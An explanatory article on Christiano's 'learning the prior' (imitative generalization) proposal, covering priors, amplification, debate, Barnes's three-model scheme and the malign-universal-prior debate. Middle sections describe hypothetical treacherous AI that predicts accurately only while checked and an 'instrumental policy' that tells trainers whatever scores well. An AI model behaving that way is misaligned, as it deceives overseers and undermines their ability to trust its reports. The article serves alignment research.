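# Learning the Prior and Imitative Generalization

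## What is a learning system's prior, and what did Christiano propose to do about it?

Learning the prior, also called imitative generalization, is an AI safety proposal for controlling how a machine learning system generalizes from its training examples to new cases. It comes from *Learning the prior* (2020), a short essay Paul Christiano wrote while working at OpenAI. Six months later, Beth Barnes (2021) restated the idea in a simplified form in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work the two had done together. In both versions, people judge which lessons to carry over from old cases to new ones, a choice that ordinary training leaves to a neural network's built-in tendencies. Barnes called it more a research proposal than an algorithm because serious questions about how to carry it out remained open.

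### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. Suppose a lamp fails to come on. Bulbs burn out more often than the power fails, so someone's prior might be 90% for a dead bulb and 10% for a power cut.

Then the person notices that the oven clock has gone dark as well. A power cut would certainly darken the clock. A dead bulb wouldn't affect it, but oven clocks fail by themselves perhaps one time in a hundred. The probabilities of seeing a dark clock under each hypothesis, 1 and 0.01, are called likelihoods. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then scales the products so that they add up to one. The products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the bulb and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the power cut, which scale to about 8% and 92%. These updated probabilities are called the posterior, and they favor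 the power cut even though the prior favored the bulb nine to one.

Evidence cannot change the relative probability of hypotheses that predict it equally well. A prankster who unplugged both the lamp and the oven would explain the dark kitchen as well as a power cut does. The two likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of the posteriors is the same as the ratio of the priors. If the power cut was a thousand times more probable than the prankster beforehand, it is still a thousand times more probable afterwards, and the prior is the only reason to dismiss the prankster.

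### What decides between functions that fit equally well

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of labelled examples, but a great many functions will do that. Suppose the examples are that 1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 4 and 3 goes to 6. "Double the number" fits them, and so does "double the number x, then add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)", because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Both rules fit the three examples equally well, so nearly everyone who picks the first is using a prior to choose it.

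Training a network also ends with one function out of the many that fit the data. Which function it ends with depends on the network's inductive bias. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a later exposition of Christiano's idea, defines this as the quality of a model's architecture and training process that makes it more likely to fit some functions than others. Inductive bias acts as a prior, but it isn't written down as a list of hypotheses with probabilities, so nobody can read through it and remove the implausible ones.

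Christiano noted that, depending on the details of training, the winning function may be the one with the smallest weights, the one the training procedure finds most easily, or the one whose performance drops least when random parts of the network are switched off during training. A person weighing hypotheses about the economy or the climate would use none of these criteria. Christiano concluded that networks need far more data than they should, which makes them more expensive to train, and that they can generalize in ways people would never endorse. By 2020 Christiano had come to see the second as a safety problem, partly because the winning function might be one that produces whatever answer will look good to the people checking.

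### Same source, different source

How much this matters in practice depends on where the new questions come from. Suppose somebody shuffles a million labelled photographs, trains a network on most of them and holds back the rest. The training and held-back photographs are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all random draws from the same source. In that case a strange inductive bias can do little hidden damage on average, because two functions that often disagree on photographs from this source will probably disagree on some of the training photographs too, and training can tell them apart. People can also measure the errors that remain. If they check a thousand random answers on the held-back photographs and find twenty mistakes, they can expect an error rate of around 2% on the others.

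Distribution shift occurs when new cases come from a different source than the data used for learning. Christiano writes D for the labelled data available for learning and D* for the new set of questions. In his forecasting example, D might hold questions from the last few years, whose answers are now known, and D* questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The future questions cannot be treated as a random sample of the past ones, however the data is shuffled. Functions that agree on all of D may disagree on D*, as the doubling rule and its rival did at the number 4, and testing on a held-back portion of D won't reveal this. The answers on D* then depend almost entirely on inductive bias.

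Barnes, who writes D′ where Christiano writes D*, uses D for the questions that people can answer, and so can train on, and D′ for the questions they care about, including many they can't answer. This case is harder than forecasting, where people can wait a few years and check, because there are some questions whose answers they will never be able to check.

### Amplification and debate

Researchers already had ways to enlarge the set of questions that people can supervise. According to Barnes, these methods extend D but don't cover everything a model might learn from its data. Christiano's proposal relies on two of them.

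The first is amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It splits a hard question into smaller ones. Barnes explained the method to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, using the example of deciding where to go on holiday. If a person could be copied, one copy could look up flight prices, another the climate in each place, and a third whether a passport is needed. Since people can't be copied, a model learns to imitate the person on these small tasks. The person then answers larger questions with that model's help, a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the process repeats. With each round, a single model can replace a tree of sub-questions one layer deeper. Christiano and colleagues showed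 that the method could learn complex behaviours efficiently, but only in algorithmic environments, not on everyday questions like the holiday example.

Debate follows a single path through the same tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents take turns making short statements for and against an answer, and that a human then judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the holiday case, one model recommends a destination, the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service costs less than the more expensive flight to the alternative. The judge considers only this line of argument, on the assumption that an opponent would have attacked any weaker point. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a later version that adds cross-examination,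 in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate to expose changes in its story.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time, working alone, can settle only the questions in a class called NP, those whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, which is a strong assumption, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. It contains the questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debaters competing to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

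Whether debate works with human judges is a separate empirical question, and recent evidence is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time based on their prior beliefs and 57.6% after a debate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement. Weighted voting among several judges raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of pooling judgments significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. This is a problem for any plan in which a model replaces the human judge to save labour, though a model trained specifically to imitate human judges, as Barnes has in mind, might do better than an ordinary weak model using its own judgment.

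Even a debate that works well has trouble with knowledge supported only by past results. In Barnes's example, a debater claims that starting from conservation of energy gives the right answer to a certain kind of physics problem more often than adding up the forces does. The claim may be true, but the only argument for it may be that the method worked on the problems tried so far. A judge could confirm it only by going back through those problems, and would have to do the same for every other claim of this kind. Much of what a network learns from its training data is probably like this.

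### The proposal

If D were small, a capable person could read all of it, draw its lessons and answer the questions in D* without machine learning. Christiano's scheme tries to recover what that person would have concluded when D has billions of examples and the person has time to read only a few pages. It searches for a body of background knowledge, Z, which in the simplest version is a text containing things like methods for extrapolating trends, assumptions about how the world works and estimates of important quantities. Z scores well if people find it plausible before seeing D, and if people who assume it is true predict the answers in D well, one question at a time. Plausibility serves as the prior and success on D as the likelihood, so the highest-scoring version, Z*, approximates what those people would have come to believe if they could have read all of D. People then use Z* to answer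 a random sample of the questions in D*, and a network learns to imitate them and answers the rest. The network still has its inductive bias, but its task is i.i.d. because the sample and the remaining questions come from the same source. The risky step, generalizing from D to D*, now depends on how people interpret Z*.

In the physics example, someone would go through the record of past problems once, and Z* would contain the lesson about energy and forces for any later judge to consult. If Z* grew too long for a person to read, amplification or debate would help that person find and weigh the relevant parts. Barnes's restatement leaves out amplification and debate to keep the explanation clear. She told Filan that nobody had a version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice, only versions that would do the right thing if efficiency didn't matter. The method still lacks a form for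 Z that a computer can search about as easily as it adjusts a network's weights and that a person can still understand.

In June 2020 Christiano published an essay on information that a model has but that people can neither check nor train it to report. He doubted that amplification or debate alone could handle this problem. *Learning the prior* followed on 5 July, with a companion essay on why a wrong prior endangers people. Christiano was by then more hopeful than a month earlier, though he admitted that the post was far from a convincing argument that the scheme was feasible. Barnes's version appeared in January 2021. By April of that year the scheme had gone through several titles, and Barnes told Filan that "none of them are good". In April 2022 Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, published *Learning the smooth prior*. Later that year, *Notes on Learning the Prior*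 explained the problem Irving had raised, which was how people could assign a probability to a Z so large that they can only ever look at a small part of it.

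## Why would a wrong prior be dangerous and not merely wasteful?

In the companion essay to *Learning the prior*, Christiano gave two reasons to treat a wrong prior as a safety problem. He granted that if neural networks need too much data and generalize oddly, this hurts people building safe and unsafe systems alike, but he expected it to hurt systems meant to serve people the most. He also expected that a learner with a poor prior would come to rely on a better reasoner inside itself, and that this reasoner might have aims of its own.

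### What a universal prior guarantees

Christiano began with an idealized learner, because its behaviour follows from definitions. Call a prior computable if some program can work out the probability it gives to any string of data. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

P(x) > c × Q(x) for every string x.

The constant c can depend on Q but not on the data. The classic universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is the distribution over outputs of a randomly chosen program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if the shortest program for Q is 1,000 bits long, c is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Solomonoff induction predicts with this prior and updates it by Bayes's rule.

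Logarithms make the guarantee easier to interpret. Forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the definition implies that

log₂ P(x) > log₂ Q(x) − log₂(1/c).

P's total score can therefore never fall behind Q's by more than log₂(1/c) bits, which is 1,000 here, however much data there is. Over a billion observations that gap is negligible, and any two universal priors end up with the same conclusions. With little data, though, they can disagree about nearly everything, because the limit is too loose to rule out even uninformative predictions. Over 500 yes-or-no observations, for example, someone who gave even odds every time would lose one bit per observation and trail a perfect forecaster by only 500 bits, which is within the limit.

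### Finding a better prior inside a worse one

Christiano pointed out that a sensible set of beliefs can enter a universal prior in two ways. It can enter directly, as a short program that makes the right predictions, or by indirect specification, in which the program is itself a better prior and the predictions come from that prior.

His example is a programming language in which every character has to be repeated ten times before it does anything. Suppose the best explanation of some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language. Written directly in the repetitive language, it takes 10,000. But a 200-character interpreter for the ordinary language takes 2,000 characters after the repetition, and the program can then be given in its original 1,000, for a total of 3,000. Even at one bit per character, the shorter version gets 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. In general, for a program of n characters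 and an interpreter of k, using the interpreter is shorter when 10k + n is less than 10n, or when k is below 0.9n. A program of 100 characters would be shorter written directly, at 1,000 characters against 2,100, so the interpreter helps only when the data are complicated enough to need a longer program.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, used a variant of the same example to show why this matters for safety. Xu imagined a version of the language Python, called python^10, that ignores characters outside quotation marks unless they appear ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest python^10 program for almost any job is that command followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the designers of python^10 had added security restrictions that Python lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass them.

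Christiano's next, more contentious claim is that drawing a random program is a poor prior even when the programming language is a good one, because an intelligent agent that knew nothing about its own world could improve on it just by thinking. The agent knows that it exists, so it can rule out hypotheses without observers. It cares about the effects of its choices, so it can also ignore hypotheses in which they have none. Most programs fail these tests, and the agent can move their probability to the rest, which include the program for the real world. If describing the agent takes fewer bits than this reasoning saves, the universal prior will make its predictions by simulating the agent.

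Xu tried to estimate both sides. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, and it can produce very rich patterns. Xu estimated that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading data off the grid might take 16 bytes together, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu guessed that it takes at least a million bytes to single out one important decision that somebody makes with a particular version of the universal prior. Agents who wanted to sway such decisions could save some of those bytes by ignoring situations that didn't interest them. Xu guessed that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion versions of the prior, and about one decision in a thousand. Together these give their predictions an advantage of a factor between a billion and a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits. The argument depends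 on these guesses about beings nobody has observed.

### Why the better reasoner might have aims of its own

An interpreter for a better language is harmless, but Christiano expected the simplest good priors to be goal-directed programs that try to predict well. The improvements in the last section come from deliberate thought about which hypotheses deserve attention, and an agent does that kind of thinking in pursuit of a goal. A year earlier, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had described the equivalent for neural networks, called mesa-optimization, in which a trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches for ways to reach some objective.

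An agent that has a goal other than prediction may still predict well for as long as good predictions keep it in use, and some of these goals may take less space to describe than "predict accurately, whatever happens". Once nobody can check its predictions, the agent no longer has a reason to be accurate. Christiano called this behaviour treacherous and thought the results could be catastrophic.

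Xu argued that a program can predict correctly a million times and then turn bad without an extra instruction for the change. This was a response to the objection that such an instruction would make it longer than a program that just keeps predicting correctly. An agent that understands its situation can work out for itself when to stop cooperating, so its program contains a goal and an ability to reason but no instruction to change after the millionth prediction.

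The data in D can't distinguish a treacherous agent from one that isn't, because both give the same answers to every question in D. If the prior favours short descriptions and the treacherous agent has the shorter one, the prior will favour that agent, and more data from the same source won't change this.

### Questions that nobody can check

Christiano's other worry, that systems meant to serve people would be handicapped, rests on his essay about inaccessible information, published a month earlier. He counted information as accessible if people can check it themselves or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also produces it, and as inaccessible otherwise. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say but not a claim about what she is thinking, even though a model may predict her words by representing her thoughts. They can read a bank statement, but it might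 be false, and they want to know how much money they actually have.

Suppose a model M gives good answers to checkable questions about Alice, and its trainers now want to use it to find out whether she is happy. They could get an honest translator, which puts what M represents about Alice into words. Or they could get what Christiano called the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer it predicts will score best with its trainers. The instrumental policy needs very little extra machinery, because M already contains a lot of information about people and what they find convincing. The honest translator needs new machinery to turn M's internal representations into statements.

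Training won't reliably select the translator. The instrumental policy optimizes the score that the trainers compute, so once M understands its training process well enough, that policy should score at least as well as the translator. It will answer truthfully wherever a lie would be caught, and it will score higher than the translator in cases where the truth looks slightly wrong to a human checker.

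Christiano thought this argument might fail for a learner that preferred fast programs to short ones. The instrumental policy has to work out what is true and then what to say, which is more work than reporting the truth, so such a learner might favour honesty. He doubted that designers could simply replace a preference for short programs with one for fast programs, because a preference for simple models seems to be an important part of why learning works. He also called the whole argument informal and saw a reasonable chance that somebody would find a solution through one of its gaps.

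People would be at a disadvantage because much of what they care about is hard to measure. Christiano asked his readers to imagine a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would lose its customers' goodwill, let its code become unmaintainable and become unable to hire, because the measurements would not reveal these problems in time. People who could ask their AI systems only checkable questions would be in a similar position. An AI system pursuing some other long-term goal could use everything it knew, provided that the goal was accessible. "Total reward over the next 50 years" might be accessible, for example, if predictions of total reward over the next 50 minutes generalized to it. The danger could therefore arise if any ambitious goal were accessible while human flourishing was not.

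*Notes on Learning the Prior* classifies the instrumental policy as mostly an outer alignment problem, because nobody can write a training objective that rewards accuracy on questions whose answers nobody can check. It classifies treacherous behaviour as an inner alignment problem, in which training produces a network with a goal different from the objective its trainers chose.

### A prior that leaves nothing to gain

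Christiano had considered many ways to accept a wrong prior and contain its consequences, but by July 2020 he preferred to correct the prior. He thought the problem arose because designers had built a system whose prior failed to capture their own beliefs, while other agents inside that prior used a better one. Those agents could then outcompete the rest and take over the system's predictions. If the system started with the right prior, an agent inside it would have nothing to offer, just as nobody writes an interpreter for a language no better than the one they already use.

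He called this a competitive prior. The standard is relative, since no neural network with limited computation will ever use the ideal prior. He wanted to rule out a network that learns a new prior which predictably outperforms the one it started with. In that case, the network's limits don't explain the worse prior, because the same network was able to learn a better one. He also thought that this approach would be more stable than containment. A system with a worse prior than it could have is always liable to adopt the better one, and its designers have to keep working to prevent this. The scheme in *Learning the prior* was his best guess about how to build a system with a competitive prior.

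### Does the argument hold for ideal induction?

The remedy assumes that the right prior gives no extra weight to a world run by some calculating agent. Christiano argued that it seems absurd to conclude from one's experiences that the world is a rational agent's dream, since there's no reason for the agent to give the real world more probability than the right prior does. Commenters on the essay were unconvinced. One suggested that the idea seems absurd only because people have learned to distrust anything that sounds mad or mystical. The commenter also doubted that the right prior makes it unlikely that we live in a simulation, and asked for Christiano's view of the simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilizations run very many simulations of people like us, then most people like us are simulated.

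Christiano replied that on a simple count most people like us probably are in simulations, and that under a more realistic weighting it is unclear. He said this was beside his point, because the simulation argument depends on our being the kind of people somebody would want to simulate. He was objecting to the much broader inference that anyone at all should believe in simulators because simulators produce realistic-looking worlds more readily than reality does. He admitted that the subject was a complicated mess he had hoped to avoid. The exchange left a gap in the case for the remedy, because if the right prior favours simulators, replacing the network's prior with it won't get rid of them.

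Cole Wyeth had much the same objection before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had reasoned that if Solomonoff induction concludes that it is probably inside a simulation, then perhaps people should take the possibility seriously too, and nothing has gone wrong. Talks with several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, partly changed Wyeth's mind. The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction describe a stream of observations without assuming that a reasoner receives them. The observations could as easily come from inside a star. A hypothesis about the ordinary universe therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner on an inhabited planet. A hypothesis about simulators who are interested only in decision-makers already implies most of that information. Any real reasoner already knows that it is a reasoner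 somewhere in the world, so it would not favor the simulation hypothesis for explaining this.

Wyeth still thought the simulators faced many obstacles. Their universe has to be simple, but intelligent life has to evolve in it without being written in. Abram Demski noticed that this probably has to happen early, because specifying a very late moment in a universe's history may take many bits. The inhabitants must then care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power to spare, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want to push the same predictions in other directions. The people they hope to influence must be able to reason about them. Even if all these conditions were met, Wyeth judged that the simulators would have no drastic advantage at the start and would lose probability as time passed without any interference. Wyeth guessed that the universal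 prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

How fast malign hypotheses lose their lead depends on how they use it. Suppose one starts 30 bits ahead of an honest hypothesis, at the lower end of Xu's range. If it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to an event that then happens, and the honest hypothesis assigned that event a probability near one, the malign hypothesis loses about 10 bits. After three such deceptions the two are level. In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth concluded that with enough data Solomonoff induction eliminates malign agents, because no program can keep mispredicting and keep its influence. He noted an exception for worlds that react to the predictions. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so a world whose events depend on its output isn't computable either, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

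Christiano answered that the agents could save their deceptions for important decisions on which nobody ever gets feedback. They lose no bits for wrong answers there, and these were the kind of questions that concerned him in the first place. But he also conceded that the malignness of the universal prior "is unlikely to be very important in realistic ...". In his view, it arises when a system is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, which is a situation to avoid for other reasons.

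### Does it carry over to trained networks?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it is incomputable. *Learning Universal Predictors* calls this a significant barrier and lists approximations that researchers have developed, such as the Speed Prior, which penalizes programs that take long to run. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist turned this into an objection to that argument. Beings inside a program can't compute the universal prior either, so they can't simulate anybody who uses it. They could simulate somebody who uses a practical substitute, but anyone who has to wait for answers will choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that has to run an entire universe before its first prediction is extremely slow. So although such beings could influence the universal prior, they can't reason about it,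 and they can't influence the substitutes that they are able to reason about.

One commenter under the post defended the use of idealizations, which theorists often work out first and correct for reality afterwards. The commenter added that a malign hypothesis doesn't have to understand the whole learner, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. But the hypothesis does need to predict more efficiently than the learner around it. A learner that used its computing power as well as possible would be safe, but the ones people build usually don't. Nostalgebraist answered that some idealizations give qualitatively wrong results, however small the departure from reality. For example, a theory of airflow that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gets the forces on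 the wing badly wrong.

Others thought that the danger never depended on Solomonoff's formula. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, held that a more general argument could replace the part about the formula. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, reduced the conditions to three: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the learner's own observations instead of a world that contains the learner, and enough reasoning power to work out what other universes might be like. Kosoy wrote that neural networks could meet all three and that any sufficiently powerful AI will need the first. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) instead took malign agents as a sign that people had not correctly specified what they wanted.

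Nostalgebraist's objection is strong against simulated universes, because a network with limited computation per answer can't run them. It is much weaker against the instrumental policy, which only requires predicting what the checkers will accept, and text written by people contains plenty of information about that. Whether training leads to this policy or to honest reporting depends on which one it finds more easily in a given network. Program length is a poor guide to this, because a network's inductive bias need not match it.

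## How does the scheme work, step by step?

Christiano introduced the scheme by starting from a case that needs no machine learning and relaxing its assumptions one at a time.

### From one forecaster to background knowledge

If D and D* each contain only a few questions, one person can read the past questions in D and forecast the answers to the future ones in D*, using their own prior.

Now suppose D* has a million questions but D is still short enough to read. People who have read D answer 10,000 questions picked at random from D*. A network learns to predict their answers and then answers the other 990,000. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the sample the validation set and the rest the prediction set. This also works for a long D if each new question depends on only a small part of it.

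The scheme uses background knowledge Z because D may have billions of examples, and the answer to any question may depend on all of them. Reading a billion examples at ten seconds each would take one person more than 300 years. Christiano instead asks people for two kinds of judgment about Z. They estimate how probable Z is before anyone looks at D, which gives Prior(Z). They also answer individual questions as if Z were true, which gives P(y | x, Z), the probability of answer y to question x given Z.

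For example, Z might contain the claim that the price of solar panels falls by 20% each time the world's total production doubles. A person can judge whether that sounds reasonable. They can also assume it is true, estimate the price in some past year from the production figures, and compare the estimate with the price recorded in D. If such estimates are consistently close, the claim gains support, and people can use it to answer questions in D* about 2035.

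### The objective

The search looks for the version of Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every example (x, y) in D, and f is a network that predicts what a person would answer. The winner is Z*. Each term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero. In natural logarithms, certainty scores 0, an even chance about −0.7 and a one-in-a-thousand chance about −6.9.

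*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes's rule. The posterior probability of Z is P(D | Z) × Prior(Z) / P(D). Since P(D) is the same for every Z, it doesn't affect which Z has the highest posterior probability. If the examples are independent given Z, then P(D | Z) is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

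Independence lets people work on one example at a time, but it means that Z has to include anything they could learn only by comparing examples. Suppose D contains growth forecasts for twenty countries in a year when a recession hit all of them. After the first few, someone reading through the list would expect bad news about the rest. But someone who sees each question alone, with a Z that leaves out the recession, is surprised twenty times, and the sum counts every surprise. Adding the recession to Z lowers its prior probability a little but avoids those twenty penalties.

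The formula uses a trained model, f, in place of a person's own probability because people are too slow to make every judgment. If D has a billion examples and the search tries a thousand versions of Z, it needs a trillion judgments. People make a small sample of them, and f learns to predict the rest. Christiano proposed training f alongside the search, on the current version of Z together with questions from both D and D*. f then only has to be accurate for versions of Z close to the current one, and he thought learning this might not be much harder than learning to answer the questions without Z.

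### Why f learns from people and not from the data

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the essay, couldn't see how to stop f from storing facts about the world in its own weights, which would make Z unnecessary. Christiano replied that training doesn't reward this: "In no case is f optimized to make good predictions about the underlying data."

In Barnes's example, labellers have to name the breeds of dogs in photographs. They know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and no guidebook exists. D is a set of photos with breed labels, D* is a set without labels, and Z is a text of instructions for recognizing each breed. Suppose a labeller sees a photo of a husky from D, a list of 100 breeds and a blank Z. The labeller can only guess, and so gives "husky" a probability of about 1%. The correct output for f is then also 1%, even though the photo's label in D is "husky".

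Training f on the labels in D would soon lead it to give "husky" 99% with any Z, even a blank one. The sum would then be the same for every Z, and the prior term would favour whichever Z claims the least. The network would also carry its own way of recognizing huskies over to D*, as in ordinary training. So the labels in D must be used only to compare versions of Z.

Steiner then suggested an analogy with the universal prior, in which the choice of programming language determines which hypotheses are short and therefore probable. Christiano broadly agreed. In the analogy, a person helped by amplification is like the programming language, Z is like the program that the search selects, and f is an efficient imitation of a reasoner too slow to run. Christiano argued that Z should stay readable because its only use is to help a person make predictions.

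### Barnes's three models

Barnes gave separate names to the networks that Christiano had described more loosely, and said which judgments each one learns from.

| Model | What it estimates | What labellers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | log Prior(Z) | How plausible is Z? |
| Model for D | log probability of y, given x from D and Z | How plausible is y as an answer to x, assuming Z? |
| Model for D* | log probability of y, given x from D* and Z* | The same question, for new cases and the final Z* |

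Labellers first judge some initial versions of Z, and the prior model and the model for D train on those judgments. The search then adds the two models' outputs for each candidate Z and moves towards candidates with higher totals. As it moves, labellers judge the new candidates, and both models train on these judgments too. Once the search settles on Z*, labellers apply it to the sample from D*, and the third model learns from their answers. In the dog example, a labeller sees a photo of a husky on grass together with the instructions in Z* and says how likely it is that the dog is a husky.

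Repeated training matters because a search for high scores tends to find texts that the prior model overrates. If the model has been trained only on short, ordinary instructions, its estimate for a long and peculiar text may be badly wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which Barnes cited for its method of collecting judgments, provides some evidence. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between texts, then trained a language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly. In their main summarization runs, they kept gathering choices and retrained the reward model 19 times. On one dataset, labellers preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those of a model trained using only choices about the original model's texts. Gathering further choices and retraining made no difference when the task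 was to continue a story in a positive tone.

Training a model to imitate people on D alone and then running it on D* would bring back the original problem. A commenter had assumed the scheme worked this way, but Christiano said that designers should never do this and should instead use two models or train one on both sets. Barnes also wanted the three models to share weights, which is compatible with this rule as long as the part that answers questions in D* has learned from people's answers to a sample of those questions.

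The scheme's guarantee is modest. According to Barnes, people can expect correct answers on D* if the models can learn to imitate human judgments when given plenty of examples from the right source. If the models are too weak to do this, their limits will also affect the generalization.

### Comparisons in place of probabilities

Few people can say whether the probability of a long text is e⁻²⁰ or e⁻³⁰. Barnes called it unreasonable to ask them to, and proposed that labellers instead compare two versions of Z, or two examples, and pick the more probable one. Christiano had also thought people might find it easier to give a ratio, Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′). Ratios are enough for the search, because adding the same constant to every log prior doesn't change the ranking.

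Ziegler and colleagues also collected comparisons instead of absolute scores, for practical reasons. In early experiments people struggled to give consistent scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, and the reward model learned a score for each text such that its chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score. Even so, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

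Scores like these are log probabilities only if people choose each option in proportion to how probable they think it is. Suppose a labeller thinks Z is nine times as probable as Z′ and picks it nine times as often. The fitted scores then differ by log 9, the true difference in log priors. A more decisive labeller with the same beliefs might pick Z 81 times as often, and the fitted difference would be log 81, which is twice as large. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, recovered complicated beliefs of simulated experts from a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. They noted that exact recovery requires knowing both the form and the amount of randomness in an expert's choices.

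The scale of the scores matters more for Z than it did for the language model. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a fixed average and spread, and they could separately adjust how much the scores counted relative to a penalty for drifting from the original model. The objective for Z has no such adjustable weight, so if the log priors are twice as large as they should be, they count twice as much as they should relative to the evidence in D.

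Large differences in log prior are also hard to measure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while noisy ones also reveal how far apart they are. If the log priors of two versions of Z differ by 40, a labeller who chose in proportion to their probabilities would pick the worse one about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. In practice, every comparison will therefore favour the same version, and the size of the gap will stay unknown. Designers could insert intermediate versions, for instance in twenty steps of 2 units each, because at a gap of 2 a labeller picks the better version about 88% of the time. But any error in estimating how decisive the labellers are would then repeat at every step.

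Limited attention causes a different kind of error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the true difference between two options as counting only in proportion to how much attention a person gives it. Equal attention across comparisons only changes the scale of the scores, but if attention varies, the fitted scores can rank the options wrongly even though most people choose correctly in every pair. Xing found inconsistencies in people's votes on pairs of language models that went beyond sampling noise and that no single scale of scores could produce. An even split between two options can also mean that the difference is large but hard to notice. For example, people may judge a long Z with one serious mistake in the middle to be just as good as the same text without it.

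Comparisons between answers have one advantage over comparisons between versions of Z. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to one, which determines the constant that comparisons alone leave unknown, but the problem of scale remains.

### The match with Bayesian updating

Barnes also described the conditions under which the scheme does exactly what Bayes's rule would do. Z has to be a complete set of beliefs, with a probability for each hypothesis, and the prior term has to measure how far these beliefs have moved from where they started. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

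KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h, p holds the probabilities before the evidence and q the ones after it. The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away. Barnes's formula adds the divergence to the sum over D. This must be a slip, because adding it would reward beliefs for straying from the prior, so the formula should subtract it.

Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, gives a proof of the corrected version. Minimizing the divergence alone returns the prior, and maximizing the fit to the data alone puts all belief on the hypotheses that fit best. Minimizing

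KL(q ‖ p) − Σ q(h) log P(D | h)

returns the Bayesian posterior, and no other set of beliefs does as well. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) writes the second term as a sum over single examples, as Christiano's objective does. The reason the result holds is short. The whole expression equals the divergence between q and the posterior plus a constant, so it is smallest when q and the posterior are identical.

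In the lamp and oven clock example, keeping the old beliefs, 90% for a dead bulb and 10% for a power cut, gives a divergence of 0 and a penalty for poor fit of 4.14, for a total of 4.14. Becoming certain of a power cut gives a divergence of 2.30 and no penalty, for a total of 2.30. The posterior, 8% for a dead bulb and 92% for a power cut, gives a divergence of 1.84 and a penalty of 0.38, for a total of 2.22, which is the lowest possible.

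### One best hypothesis or a full posterior?

Becoming certain of the power cut is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Christiano's essay instead describes Z as a full posterior, which could include a statement such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the number of people that one infected person typically infects early in an epidemic. Prior(Z) in his essay is really the divergence between Z and the prior. Barnes also told Filan that the search should return the best distribution, not a point estimate.

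*Notes on Learning the Prior* disputes that the written proposals achieve this. Christiano's essay also describes Z* as the assumptions, models and estimates that work best on the historical data, which sounds like a single choice of Z*. The *Notes* found only a MAP estimate wherever anyone had described the procedure concretely, and so adopted that reading.

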